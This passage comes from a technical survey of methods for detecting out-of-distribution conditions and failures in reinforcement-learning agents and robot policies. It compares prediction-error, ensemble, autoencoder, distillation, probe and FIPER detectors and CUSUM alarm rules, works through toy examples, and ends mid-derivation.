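Real dynamics are rarely as simple as "add 1". A bump in the track might send the cart left or right by 1 unit with equal probability. A model that returns only an average predicts no movement and is wrong every time. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, deal with this by using an ensemble of networks that each output a probability distribution over next states. Their detector, PEDM, draws samples ŝ from these distributions and keeps the smallest error:

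score = min_i ‖s_{t+1} − ŝ_{t+1}^(i)‖

At the bump, some samples will be near each of the two normal outcomes, so the score is close to 0 whichever way the cart goes. When the cart stays at 5 after an ordinary push, even the nearest sample is usually far away, so the score is high.

Taking the minimum makes PEDM less sensitive where the next state is hard to predict. Suppose that on a rough stretch of track, a push moves the cart by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If PEDM draws ten samples, there is a 64% chance that at least one lands within 0.2 of where a stuck cart would be. A single stuck step there looks normal, and only a series of them would be suspicious.

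### Looking further ahead

Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, use networks with a memory, since one observation may not contain everything that affects the next. Their detector predicts one step, treats the prediction as an observation, and repeats this until it reaches a chosen horizon Δ. Five models generate eight possible futures each. The score is the average distance between the 40 predictions and the observation o_t that arrives Δ steps later:

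A_t = (1/40) Σ ‖o_t − ô_t^(i)‖₁

The double bars with subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute errors over all sensors. At the cart's bump, this average is about 1 even when everything is normal, because half of the predictions are on the wrong side. The smallest error works better for outcomes like this.

A long horizon helps detect slow changes. Suppose wear in the mechanism makes each push move the cart by 1.02 instead of 1. The error after one step is 0.02, or 0.2 standard deviations, which is too small to detect. Over k steps the error grows to 0.02k, while independent random variation grows to 0.1√k. The ratio of error to variation is therefore 0.2√k, which is about 0.9 after 20 steps and 2 after 100. Danesh and Fern tried horizons of 1, 10 and 20 steps and found that longer ones helped with slowly drifting sensors. Averaged over all faults, the three horizons did about equally well.

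They also write that the horizon sets a minimum delay before an alarm. This seems too strict for a detector that makes a new prediction at every step, because it already has an earlier prediction to compare with the first faulty observation. The delay comes from waiting for a small error to accumulate.

*A Simple Way to Incorporate Novelty Detection in World Models* (2023) describes a method for agents that already learn a world model. It scores novelty by the mismatch between the states the model predicts and those the agent observes, so developers don't have to train a separate predictor.

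Prediction errors can fail to show that a sensor fault is persisting. If the position sensor starts reading 2 units too high and stays that way, the first faulty reading is 8 instead of 6, which is an error of 20 deviations. But the model then starts from 8 and predicts 9, and the sensor reads 9, so the score returns to normal one step after the fault began.

Correlated noise has the same effect. The difference between two neighbouring noise values has a standard deviation of 1.41 if they are independent, but only 0.32 if their correlation is 0.95. A model that adds the usual change to the latest reading will therefore make smaller errors once the noise becomes correlated, and a detector that looks for large errors will miss it. This probably helps explain why *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* found that PEDM was near chance on most kinds of correlated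 noise. DEXTER did much better on most of them, but PEDM was far ahead on most severe faults in the actions and forces, so the study suggests combining the two.

Another weakness of prediction error is that it can be measured only after an action, so using it to judge the next action means assuming that the strange conditions will continue. Disagreement among an ensemble's predictions can be computed before the agent acts, because it requires only the current state and the proposed action. It is measured as the variance of the predictions, which tends to be high where the training data were sparse. For the cart, however, every model in the ensemble predicts 6, so the disagreement is close to 0 before the push and remains so if the cart is stuck. A rule could reasonably use both scores, because disagreement can show that the models have little experience with an action and prediction error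 can show that the world has changed.

### What the autoencoder's guarantee covers

In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) aim to use one detector to catch both states that the agent rarely visited in training and environments that respond differently than they did in training. They use a conditional variational autoencoder, which compresses the new state into a few numbers, with some randomness, and reconstructs it using the previous state as context. They argue that the reconstruction will be accurate only for transitions that were common in training, so a large error would indicate either problem.

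Unlike an ordinary dynamics model, the autoencoder receives the outcome it is supposed to score. In the cart example, it compresses the reading 5 and may well return 5, even though a push should have produced 6, depending on how tightly the network has to compress. The context contains the previous state but not the action, which is adequate only while the policy always takes the same action in the same state.

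Prashant and colleagues claim a guarantee for their detector based on conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from calibration data. They train five autoencoders, run them on M normal transitions and sort the 5M reconstruction errors from smallest to largest. The threshold is the error at position δ × 5M. The detector raises an alarm if all five errors for a new transition reach the threshold. According to the paper, this guarantees a true positive rate of 1 − δ, so with δ = 0.05 the detector should catch 95% of abnormal transitions.

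The calibration data contain no abnormal transitions, so they cannot determine how many of them the detector will catch. The calibration does control how the detector treats normal transitions. With δ = 0.05, the threshold is low enough that 95% of the errors on normal transitions exceed it. On average, 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 of a normal transition's five errors fall below the threshold, so at most 25% of normal transitions have any error below it. Between 75% and 95% of normal transitions will therefore have all five errors above the threshold and raise an alarm.

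The calculation applies to abnormal transitions only on the assumption that their errors are at least as large as those of normal transitions. Even then, it guarantees a detection rate of only 75%, because all five errors have to reach the threshold. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate comes with a high false positive rate, and they use several autoencoders partly to reduce false positives.

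The same procedure gives a more useful guarantee if δ is large. With δ = 0.95, at most about 5% of normal transitions raise an alarm, provided that they resemble the calibration transitions. This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee how many faults the detector finds. The experiments don't test either version of the guarantee, because they report AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. The detector had a higher AUROC than earlier detectors in most of the tests, and that result is valid whether or not the guarantee holds.

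### Running the model backwards

A large prediction error can mean that something is wrong, or merely that the transition is hard to predict. Mittag and colleagues tried to separate these cases with a second model that runs backwards. The forward model q_f gives the probability of the next state from the current state and action. The reverse model q_r gives the probability of the current state from the next state and the same action. Their signal starts from the difference:

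i_t = ln q_f(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) − ln q_r(s_t | s_{t+1}, a_t)

If rough ground makes prediction difficult in both directions, both terms should drop by a similar amount and their difference stay the same. But a fault might affect one direction more than the other. The idea comes from physics, where some processes look different when a film of them is played backwards.

The detector, called ACTI, compares i_t with its mean μ(t) and standard deviation σ(t) at the same step of normal runs:

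z_t = |i_t − μ(t)| / σ(t)

It then averages the last 20 values. Because of the absolute value, an unusually low i_t counts as much as an unusually high one. In a simple brick-breaking game, the score had an AUROC of 0.922 with the absolute value and about 0.5, which is chance level, without it.

ACTI had the best average AUROC of the fifteen detectors, but this does not show that the physics helped. Mittag and colleagues also built a control, ACTI-Forward, with the same network size, training, calibration and averaging but no reverse model. The full detector's AUROC was 0.002 lower than the control's, which was not a significant difference (95% interval −0.004 to 0.001). ACTI-Forward had a slightly but significantly better AUPRC and raised the alarm about two steps sooner. A version with only the reverse model also performed about as well as the full detector.

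Mittag and colleagues caution that this does not prove the detectors are equivalent, but they recommend the forward-only version. The interval indicates that any benefit on the faults they tested is probably small. They suggest that the calibration at each step already corrects for predictable difficulty, and that the two models' errors may be correlated because both learned from the same transitions.

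The cart shows how the comparison could even hide a fault. The forward model predicts a change of +1, but the actual change is 0, an error of ten standard deviations. The reverse model predicts −1, so its error is the same size. Both log-probabilities drop by 50, so i_t doesn't change and the fault goes undetected. Real models are less symmetrical, which is presumably why ACTI still worked. But a method that cancels difficulties common to both directions will also cancel the effect of any fault that affects both equally.

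The useful parts of ACTI were therefore fairly ordinary. Calibrating each step separately, instead of using one mean and deviation for the whole run, increased AUROC by 0.009 and raised the alarm 16 steps earlier. This works when all runs follow a similar timetable, as they do in these simulations. The delivery robot may be crossing a road at step 300 on one trip and waiting at a door on the next, so its developers would have to calibrate by type of situation instead.

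### Which changes each signal detects

The table applies three of the signals to the cart. In training, the cart moved back and forth between positions 0 and 20 and never stood still for long. Its only sensor measures position.

| Change | Distance or density of the latest reading | Features of the last ten readings | One-step prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cart is stuck at 5 | Misses it | Detects it after a few steps | Detects it at the first push |
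| The sensor reads 2 units too high | Misses it, except near position 20 | Detects the jump while it is in the window | Detects it for one step |
| Each push moves the cart by 1.02 | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it, but a long horizon may detect it |
| Readings arrive three steps late | Misses it | Misses it once the delay has begun | Detects it when the cart reverses |
| The track continues past 20 | Detects it | Detects it | Misses it if pushes work as before |
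| The goal has moved from 20 to 10 | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

The delayed readings show why the commands matter. While the agent keeps pushing to the right, each late reading is 1 higher than the one before, as the model predicts. When the agent starts pushing to the left, the readings keep rising for three more steps. The model predicts a change of −1 but the reading changes by +1, an error of 20 deviations. The lunar lander test fits this pattern, with AUROCs on delayed observations of 0.73 for PEDM and 0.51 for DEXTER.

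On the longer track, the transitions remain easy to predict, but the agent may not have learned how to act there. Mittag and colleagues added a Mahalanobis distance for the combination of state and action to cover such cases. It did not improve AUROC, and it delayed the alarm by about five steps. But the four faults in that comparison, three that corrupt observations and one stuck actuator, also disturb the transitions, so the result does not show whether the distance helps when an agent enters a new place where the physics is the same.

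No signal in the table detects the moved goal, because nothing in the readings or the cart's motion has changed. A sensor for the goal would help only if the detector used its output. The misplaced coin in CoinRun posed the same problem.

### Unusual is not the same as harmful

None of these scores contains a reward, the value of an action, or the result of switching to the fallback policy. If the goal is further along the track, a tailwind that moves the cart by 2 instead of 1 brings it there sooner, but the prediction error is still ten deviations, the same as for the stuck cart.

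Mittag and colleagues confirmed that such detectors do not respond to rewards. When they let only the rewards drift, the scores did not change, because none of the detectors used the rewards. The AUROC of a control detector that did receive them rose from 0.51 to 0.96 as the drift became stronger.

The size of a physical change is also a poor guide to how much reward an agent loses. Danesh and Fern measured the reward trained agents earned under eight kinds of fault. Their lunar lander averaged 213.5 without faults. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in a small share of its sensors lowered this to 185.8, while changing gravity from 9.8 to a value between 9 and 10 lowered it to 100.5. Noise of that size is easy to detect in a single reading, but a change in gravity of at most 8% has only a small effect on each step. A detector that ranked the two faults by one-step prediction error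 could easily rate the noise as more harmful.

Developers can measure how the score relates to damage for faults they can simulate. They could run the agent under each fault, record the score and the return, and set a lower threshold for the kinds of change that greatly reduce the return. But the results apply only to that agent and those faults. A retrained agent might cope with the weaker gravity, and the same prediction error would then no longer justify taking away control. *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats the effect of detection on a system's safety as a separate research question.

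## Scoring the agent's own uncertainty and internal activations

A tailwind raises a dynamics model's prediction error whether or not the robot can handle it. The policy's action probabilities, value estimates and activations (the intermediate numbers its network computes) may distinguish these cases, because they depend on what the network has learned to do. But they also reflect the network's mistakes, so the policy gives "roll forward" as high a probability on clear ice as it does in summer.

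### Missing data, chance and equally good actions

*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness that more data of the same kind cannot explain. The paper's example is a model of how far cars travel on a highway in a given time. If the records leave out the cars' speeds, more of the same records will not explain why the distances vary. If the records include speed but every car drove equally fast, the effect of a higher speed is uncertain, and data from faster cars would reduce that uncertainty.

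Which kind of uncertainty applies therefore depends on the sensors. For a robot that cannot measure slipperiness, whether it gets stuck on clear ice is a matter of chance.

A policy that outputs probabilities adds a complication, because it may spread them over several actions that are equally good. The usual measure of spread is the entropy:

H(p) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), summed over the actions a

Suppose the delivery robot can pass a bollard on either side and gives each side a probability of 0.5. The entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two actions, although neither choice is a mistake. On the ice, the robot chooses to roll forward with probability 1, so the entropy is 0, but half of these attempts fail. An alarm based on high entropy alone would go off at the bollard and stay silent on the ice.

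An ensemble of agents makes it possible to split the entropy into two parts. If q is the average of the agents' probabilities p_i, then

H(q) = average of H(p_i) + average of D(p_i‖q)

The first part is the agents' own randomness, and the second is their disagreement. The agent ensemble in the streaming study used the second part, multiplied by the number of agents. In the earlier example with three agents that gave the higher bitrate probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, the total is 0.67 in natural logarithms, of which 0.50 is randomness and 0.17 is disagreement. If every agent passes the bollard on a random side, the disagreement is 0, as it should be. But if half of the agents always go left and the other half always go right, all of the entropy is disagreement, and still nothing is wrong. (This probably explains why the agent ensemble did worse than the value ensemble in streaming.)

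### Why ensembles disagree away from the data

Suppose the robot times itself on a ramp, with five runs at each of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 degrees. Wind and passers-by make the times vary with a standard deviation σ of 1 second. The developers fit a straight line to the 25 results. If other robots repeat the exercise, their lines will differ slightly, and at slope x the standard deviation between the lines is

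σ × √(1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(x_i − x̄)²)

Here n is 25, the average slope x̄ is 2, and the sum is 50. The lines differ by 0.2 seconds at 2 degrees and by 1.4 seconds at 12 degrees, because a small difference in tilt produces a larger gap further from the data. With a hundred times as many runs, these figures drop to 0.02 and 0.14 seconds, but the variation of 1 second between individual runs stays the same.

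Now suppose the wheels start slipping at 8 degrees, so that a 12-degree ramp takes 20 seconds longer than any of the lines predicts. After 2,500 runs per robot, the predictions differ by only a fraction of a second, but all are wrong by about 20 seconds. The extra data from gentle slopes has reduced the spread of the predictions but not their error on the ramp.

Neural networks are more flexible than lines, but something similar can happen with them. Training pushes an ensemble's members toward similar outputs on the training data but not elsewhere, so their outputs will often differ there. But the members usually share an architecture, a training method and a dataset, so they may extrapolate in the same wrong way, as critics in CoinRun might when the coin moves.

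Sedlmeier and colleagues rely on an older result that epistemic uncertainty is approximately inversely proportional to the density of the training data. The approximation has limits even when the ensemble's models are straight lines. If half of the training slopes went up at 5 degrees and half went down at the same angle, there would be no data on level ground, yet the lines would differ least there. This may be an advantage, because a robot that manages both slopes can probably manage level ground, but it means that ensemble disagreement measures something other than unfamiliarity.

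### Ensembles and dropout in 2020

Sedlmeier and colleagues compared ensembles with dropout, which uses a single network and takes less compute. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons, so repeated passes over the same input give different outputs, and the variance of these outputs serves as the uncertainty estimate. They used concrete dropout, which learns how often to switch neurons off, and ran the network 40 or 80 times per input. Their ensembles had ten output layers on shared hidden layers. In some versions, they also added the output of a fixed random network to each member to keep the members diverse. All of these networks estimated the value of each action.

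One test was a small grid with two rooms, where the agent walked from a random start on the left to a random goal on the right. The changed versions shifted the range of starts to the right and the range of goals to the left, one column at a time. The other test was a lunar lander whose landing pad moved further and further from its training positions. The detector flagged a step if its uncertainty was more than one standard deviation above the training average.

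The F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged steps that come from a changed version) and recall (the share of steps from the changed version that the detector flags):

| | Ensembles | Concrete dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.674 to 0.958 | 0.020 to 0.738 |
| Lunar lander | Up to 0.903 | 0.280 to 0.484 |

The ensembles' scores rose as the changes became larger, but dropout's did not consistently do so. On the grid, the ensemble's uncertainty also increased as the agent's return fell. Dropout's uncertainty dropped sharply between two versions, even though the return also fell between them.

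The lowest ensemble score is worse than it looks, because a detector that flags every step has an F1 of 0.667 if both classes are the same size. A low score is hardly surprising for the mildest change, since 64% of its combinations of start and goal columns could also occur in training. F1 also increases with the share of steps that come from the changed version, and an agent that gets lost there may well take more steps, which could partly explain the high scores.

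Sedlmeier and colleagues explain dropout's failure by citing researchers who saw the same result in image classifiers and attributed it to dropout's lower capacity and less diverse predictions. This is plausible, but in Sedlmeier's experiment the ensemble members also shared most of their weights. The dropout network was also trained with a different loss function, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how uncertainty was measured. The experiment is a good reason to distrust this form of dropout in reinforcement learning, but it doesn't prove that all forms fail.

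### Searching for disagreement before deployment

An ensemble at run time measures disagreement only on the inputs that occur. In *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024) instead search a range of possible inputs for disagreement before deployment, and use the result to decide which agents to keep. They assume that successful agents make similar decisions while unsuccessful ones err in different ways, and call this the Karenina hypothesis after the first line of *Anna Karenina*.

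For two agents N₁ and N₂ and a range of inputs Ψ, they compute the largest disagreement:

max over x in Ψ of |N₁(x) − N₂(x)|

A verifier, a program that either finds an input meeting a given condition or proves that none exists, makes this possible. Amir and colleagues join both agents into one network with a shared input, then use the verifier to look for an input on which the outputs differ by at least, say, 50. If there is none, they try 25, and they keep halving the interval until they find the maximum. An agent's score is its average maximum disagreement with the others. The procedure removes the quarter of the agents with the highest scores, recomputes the scores of the rest and repeats.

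They tested the method on three control tasks, each with 16 agents that had all done well in training. In Cartpole, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and the new conditions included a much longer platform. In Mountain Car, a car must climb out of a valley, and the new goal was further up the hill. Aurora is a network controller that sets how fast a computer sends data. It trained with initial rates of 0.3 to 1.5 times the link's capacity, and the new conditions included rates up to 8 times capacity.

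| Task | Agents that did poorly in new conditions | Agents that did well | Agents kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| Mountain Car | 4 | 12 | 5 |
| Aurora | 9 | 7 | 3 |

Every agent the method kept was good. For Aurora, it removed all nine poor agents but also four good ones. The calculation took 24,000 verifier queries, 12 of which timed out after twelve hours.

Searches that used less computation were less reliable. When Amir and colleagues replaced the verifier with gradient methods, which adjust an input step by step to increase disagreement between agents, the methods underestimated the maximum disagreement for 61 of the 120 pairs of Cartpole agents. The final selection then included at least one bad agent under each of three removal rules. Bad agents also survived in some versions of the Mountain Car and Aurora tests when the researchers used 1,000 random inputs instead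 of a search.

They also formed all 560 possible trios of Cartpole agents and measured each trio's variance on 10,000 random inputs from the new range. Even the trio with the lowest variance contained an agent that did badly on the long platform. Low disagreement on a large sample therefore doesn't guarantee that every agent in an ensemble will perform well, although the trio may still have disagreed in the few states where that agent went wrong.

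The Karenina hypothesis is hard to reconcile with Rotman and colleagues' conjecture that good streaming agents choose different actions, even though Schapira co-wrote both studies. The tasks may explain the difference, because a pole that leans to the left allows few good responses, while a video can be streamed in many reasonable ways. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a single solution. Among the Aurora agents that the method removed, the average maximum disagreement was 20.7 for pairs of good agents and 26.2 for pairs of bad ones, so good agents could also differ a great deal.

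The method cannot replace a run-time rule. Engineers have to specify the input range in advance, and the verifier can handle only certain types of network. Using the surviving agents as a run-time ensemble could also make errors harder to detect. The procedure selected them because they agree throughout the range, so they are less likely to disagree when they are all wrong.

### Random network distillation

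Random network distillation needs only two networks and works with any policy. The target network g has random weights that never change. The predictor network f trains to reproduce the target's output on normal data. At run time the score is the distance between the two outputs:

s(x) = ‖f(x) − g(x)‖

The target's output is meaningless, but it must be too complicated for a predictor to learn fully from a limited set of examples. Suppose the target is g(x) = x², the predictor is a straight line, and the training inputs lie between 0 and 1. The best line, x − 1/6, is off by at most 0.17 in that range. At x = 3 the target gives 9 and the line gives 2.83, an error of 6.17, because training reduced the error only where there were data.

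Randomness in the world causes errors in a dynamics model but not in this predictor, so the score responds mainly to missing data. If a cart may bounce left or right at a bump, its next position is unpredictable, but the target always returns the same output for the same input, so the predictor can learn it exactly.

If the target had also been a straight line, the predictor would have matched it everywhere and the score would have stayed at 0. Selby and Staley (2022), in *A Decision Metric for the Use of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy*, seem to have had this problem with an agent playing a version of the game Breakout. The agent trained on a black background, and they tested the detector on six increasingly light shades of grey. The scores overlapped too much to be useful, and Selby and Staley suspected that the predictor was extrapolating too well. They replaced the target's output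 p with sin(βp), which oscillates and is harder to extrapolate. With β = 3, the scores separated much better.

They chose β using the same shades the detector had to recognise, and they concede that real changes won't be known in advance. They also didn't test whether the agent played worse on grey. The way they computed the score could have contributed to the weak separation. As they describe it, the score is the mean of 256 signed differences, so errors of +2 and −2 cancel, whereas the distance in the formula above would count both.

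### Distances between activations

Witty and colleagues found that their Amidar agent did worse as the activations in its last layer moved further from those in training. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a detector on a similar distance. They use the layer just before the output and sort the training states by the action that the agent chose. For each action c, they compute the mean μ_c and the covariance Σ_c of the activations f(s). The score of a new state is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest group:

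M(s) = min_c (f(s) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (f(s) − μ_c)

Separate groups keep the detector from treating any empty space between the activations for "left" and "right" as normal.

Zhang and colleagues first compress the activations to 50 numbers. If each group follows a bell-shaped distribution, a normal state's squared distance to its own group exceeds 67.5 only 5% of the time, so 67.5 can serve as the threshold without calibration. The nearest group is never farther away than the state's own group, so the false-alarm rate should be at most 5%.

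They tested this on six Atari games, using equal numbers of normal and abnormal frames, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. A robust version of the detector estimates each mean and covariance from the most tightly packed part of the data. A selection of the results:

| Game | Abnormal frames | Accuracy, ordinary version | Accuracy, robust version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Slight random noise | 51.6% | 63.2% |
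| Breakout | Twice as much noise | 63.3% | 88.5% |
| Breakout | Changes designed to mislead the agent | 88.3% | 90.8% |
| Breakout | Frames from Asterix | 50.4% | 90.6% |
| Asterix | Frames from Space Invaders | 49.4% | 46.4% |
| Fishing Derby | Frames from Tutankham | 50.4% | 62.0% |

In eight of the twelve tests with frames from a different game, the ordinary version did little or no better than guessing. The agent's network presumably produced fairly typical activations for those frames. Accuracy was higher in the other four tests, reaching 99.1% when Enduro frames appeared in Tutankham.

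Part of the robust version's lead may come from a stricter effective threshold. A covariance fitted to tightly packed data is smaller, which makes every distance larger, even for normal frames. On Enduro, a racing game, the robust version's accuracy was 95.9% for nearly every kind of abnormal frame, as expected if it caught all of them and also flagged about 8% of normal frames. The ordinary version reached 99.4% on misleading frames, so it can't have flagged much more than 1% of normal ones. Comparing AUROCs would show whether the robust version also ranks frames better.

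The labels in this experiment mark abnormal frames, not bad actions. The misleading changes come closest to testing reliability, because they were meant to make the agent choose its least likely action. Both versions detected these changes well on most games.

### Probes trained on successes and failures

Developers who have recorded failures can train a detector on them directly. A probe is a small model that receives a policy's activations and predicts a property of interest. The simplest one computes a weighted sum of the activations f and turns it into a probability:

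P(failure) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · f + b)))

Training sets the probe's weights w and constant b so that its output is high on failed rollouts and low on successful ones. SAFE (2025) applies this to robot policies. Unlike a distance score, a probe can score low despite unfamiliar details that don't affect the outcome, and can score high in a familiar situation where the policy often fails.

A probe can also score well without detecting anything about how the current run is going. Suppose a robot arm fails in 10 of 100 runs when picking up cups and in 80 of 100 when picking up plates. A probe that has learned only to tell plates from cups has an AUROC of 0.85 over all 200 runs, but 0.5 within either task.

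Elapsed time is another shortcut, because failed runs often continue until a time limit. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, concluded that a score added up over the whole run detected failures mainly because those runs were longer. A probe can use the same shortcut if the policy's activations encode how far the task has progressed. It might also learn the lighting on the day when most of the failures happened. Or it may detect that the cup is already on the floor, which is accurate but too late to help.

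Some of these shortcuts are easy to test for. Developers can compute AUROC separately for each task and at matched time steps, or evaluate the probe on tasks that it never trained on. Interpretability research, which studies what a network's internal activations represent, offers further checks:

- Train other probes to predict the object, the elapsed time and the lighting from the same activations. If removing that information from the activations also destroys the failure prediction, the probe probably relied on it.
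- Record pairs of runs that differ only in something that causes failure, such as a grip that is one centimetre off, and check whether the probe's output changes before the cup falls.
- Shift the activations along the probe's direction w while the policy runs. If the policy's behaviour changes, the policy uses something that the probe measures. If it doesn't, the probe may still be a good predictor, but it is reading a by-product.

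None of this helps if the network has discarded the necessary information, because a probe cannot then recover it from the activations. Trinh and colleagues suspected that this had happened to information about the coin in CoinRun.

### FIPER

Römer and colleagues' system, FIPER, combines a novelty score with an uncertainty score and needs no recorded failures. It monitors robot policies that learned from human demonstrations. These policies turn random noise into a plan of 8 or 16 actions, carry out the first 4 or 8, and then make a new plan. Because the noise is random, running the policy several times on the same observation gives different plans.

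The novelty score applies random network distillation to the embedding, the list of numbers that the policy's encoder produces from its observations. Römer and colleagues found that embeddings worked much better than raw camera images, probably because the encoder has already filtered out details that don't affect the policy's actions. The predictor trains on 50 successful runs for simulated tasks and 10 for real ones.

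FIPER's uncertainty score is action-chunk entropy. At each decision, FIPER samples between 30 and 256 plans and converts them into positions of the robot's hand. For each future step, it divides space into small cells, counts how many plans place the hand in each cell, and computes the entropy of those counts. The score is the sum of these entropies over all steps of the plan.

Variance would be a poor substitute for entropy. Suppose half of the plans put the hand 30 centimetres to the left of an obstacle and half put it 30 centimetres to the right. The standard deviation is 30 centimetres, but the plans occupy only two cells if each cell is 5 centimetres wide, so the entropy is 1 bit. If the plans are instead spread evenly from 20 centimetres left to 20 centimetres right, through the obstacle, the standard deviation falls to about 12 centimetres, but the entropy rises to 3 bits because the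 plans fill eight cells. Entropy can still be high when many actions are equally good, since eight good routes would also give 3 bits. FIPER deals with this by comparing the score with those of successful runs, but if the demonstrations varied a lot, the threshold will be high and FIPER may miss failures.

FIPER adds up each score over a window of recent decisions and raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds. Römer and colleagues reason that a policy can often handle an unfamiliar observation, and that successful runs also contain moments of high entropy. Requiring both sums to be high should therefore prevent many false alarms. However, it also means that FIPER raises no alarm when a policy heads confidently for the wrong goal in an unfamiliar scene, because the entropy is then low.

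The tests covered five tasks:

- Sorting: a robot arm pushes two blocks into boxes of the matching colour.
- Stacking: an arm places blocks on a target area.
- PushT: a simulated agent pushes a T-shaped object into position.
- Pretzel: a real arm folds a rope into a pretzel shape.
- PushChair: a real mobile robot pushes a chair under a table.

Römer and colleagues caused failures by changing the sizes of objects or their starting positions. For Pretzel, they also twisted the rope around its own axis. The twist is invisible in the first image and shows only when the rope springs back after the robot has laid it down.

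They measured how often each method flagged failed and successful runs, and when the first correct alarm came, as a fraction of the maximum length of a run. Their combined score gives a correct alarm less credit the later it comes. An alarm on a failed run earns 1 minus its time, a successful run without an alarm earns 1, and the score is the average of the two group averages. A detector that never raises an alarm scores 0.5, and so does one that always raises it at the first step. The averages over the five tasks were:

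| Method | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged | Time of alarm | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER | 92% | 35% | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Its action entropy alone | 92% | 44% | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Its novelty score alone | 89% | 55% | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| logpZO (how probable the embedding is) | 55% | 16% | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| STAC (whether successive plans agree) | 52% | 17% | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| PCA-kmeans (distance to the nearest cluster of embeddings) | 99% | 76% | 0.09 | 0.57 |
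| RND-A (random network distillation on actions) | 43% | 20% | 0.34 | 0.56 |

FIPER achieved a balanced accuracy of 78%, against 69% for the best earlier method. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. Combining the scores helped, mostly by reducing false alarms. When either score alone could trigger the alarm, the system caught every failure but flagged 95% of the successful runs.

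FIPER had the highest combined score on only one task, PushChair. It scored slightly below RND-A on Sorting, and below PCA-kmeans on Stacking and STAC on PushT. On Pretzel, action entropy by itself scored 0.75, against 0.68 for FIPER. FIPER stands out because it did reasonably well on every task, while each of the earlier methods failed badly on at least one.

A false-alarm rate of 35% is still high. If a robot fails in 100 of 1,000 runs, FIPER would flag 92 of the failures and 315 of the successes, so about three in four alarms would be false. The rate might be lower in ordinary use, because many of the successful test runs involved changed objects. The thresholds used for these results don't guarantee a limit on false alarms. A conformal version had the same accuracy and flagged only 16% of successful runs, but it missed 28% of failures and raised its alarms later, at 0.47 instead of 0.30.

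Römer and colleagues trained the novelty predictor and set its threshold on the same successful runs, which probably makes the threshold too low and may cause some of the false alarms. They acknowledge that the theory requires separate runs for the two steps and suggest that separating them might help.

They also chose each method's window length and threshold type to maximise its combined score over the five tasks, apparently on the same runs that they report. This treats the methods fairly equally but probably makes all of the results somewhat optimistic. The two real tasks had only 20 test runs each. In the pretzel task, ten runs failed and ten succeeded, so one more false alarm would lower the balanced accuracy by 5 percentage points.

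## Turning scores over time into an alarm

A threshold that only 1% of normal steps exceed can still raise false alarms in most normal sessions. A session in the streaming study has 240 decisions, so if false alarms occur independently at each of them, the chance of at least one in a normal session is 1 − 0.99^240, or 91%. To lower that chance to 5%, developers would need a threshold that only one normal step in about 4,700 exceeds, and mild problems would rarely reach it.

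### Windows and repeated alarms

One remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row. The novelty detector in the streaming study waited for three. If false alarms are independent and occur at 1% of steps, only about 0.024% of normal sessions contain three in a row. Most of this apparent improvement depends on the false alarms being independent.

On real networks, the detector's neighbouring windows share 13 of their 14 chunks, so whatever makes one window look strange is usually still there in the next. Suppose that 1% of steps still give a false alarm, but each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another at the next step. About 18% of normal sessions then contain three false alarms in a row, more than 700 times as many as if false alarms were independent.

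Averages have the same problem. The standard deviation of an average of twenty scores is 0.22 times that of a single score if the scores are independent, but 0.74 times if neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.9.

Waiting also makes some faults harder to detect. A rule that needs three alarms in a row never fires on a fault that appears only at every second step, and an average over twenty steps dilutes a fault that lasts only two. Both methods can still work well. Developers should measure their false alarms by running the complete rule on whole normal runs, not by multiplying single-step rates.

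### Cumulative sums

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, has no fixed window. At each step it adds the latest score, subtracts a small allowance called the slack, and never falls below zero:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + z_t − k)

Here z_t is the score rescaled so that normal steps have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and k is the slack. The alarm sounds when C_t reaches the threshold h.

Suppose the slack is 0.5, the bar is 5, and a problem shifts the score from 0 to 1. The sum grows by 0.5 per step and reaches the bar after 10 steps. A single spike of 4 raises the sum to only 3.5, and seven steps with a score of 0 bring it back to zero.

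Real scores vary around these values. If they are independent and bell-shaped, a standard approximation still gives an average delay of about 10 steps, with about 940 steps between false alarms. A single-step threshold with equally rare false alarms would take an average of 52 steps to detect the same shift. (It would be slightly faster than the CUSUM for a large jump.)

With one false alarm per 940 steps, roughly a fifth of normal 240-step sessions still contain a false alarm. Raising the alarm threshold from 5 to about 6.6 reduces this to around 5% and delays detection by only three steps, because the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold while the delay grows linearly. Correlated scores would again cause more false alarms than calculated here.

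The slack determines which shifts add up. A lasting shift of 0.4 is smaller than a slack of 0.5, so the sum tends to fall back to zero, and an alarm may take a very long time. The usual choice is half the smallest shift worth detecting, and it follows from the likelihood ratio. If a problem shifts a bell-shaped score by δ, then the logarithm of how much more probable a value z is with the problem than without it is

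δz − δ²/2 = δ(z − δ/2)

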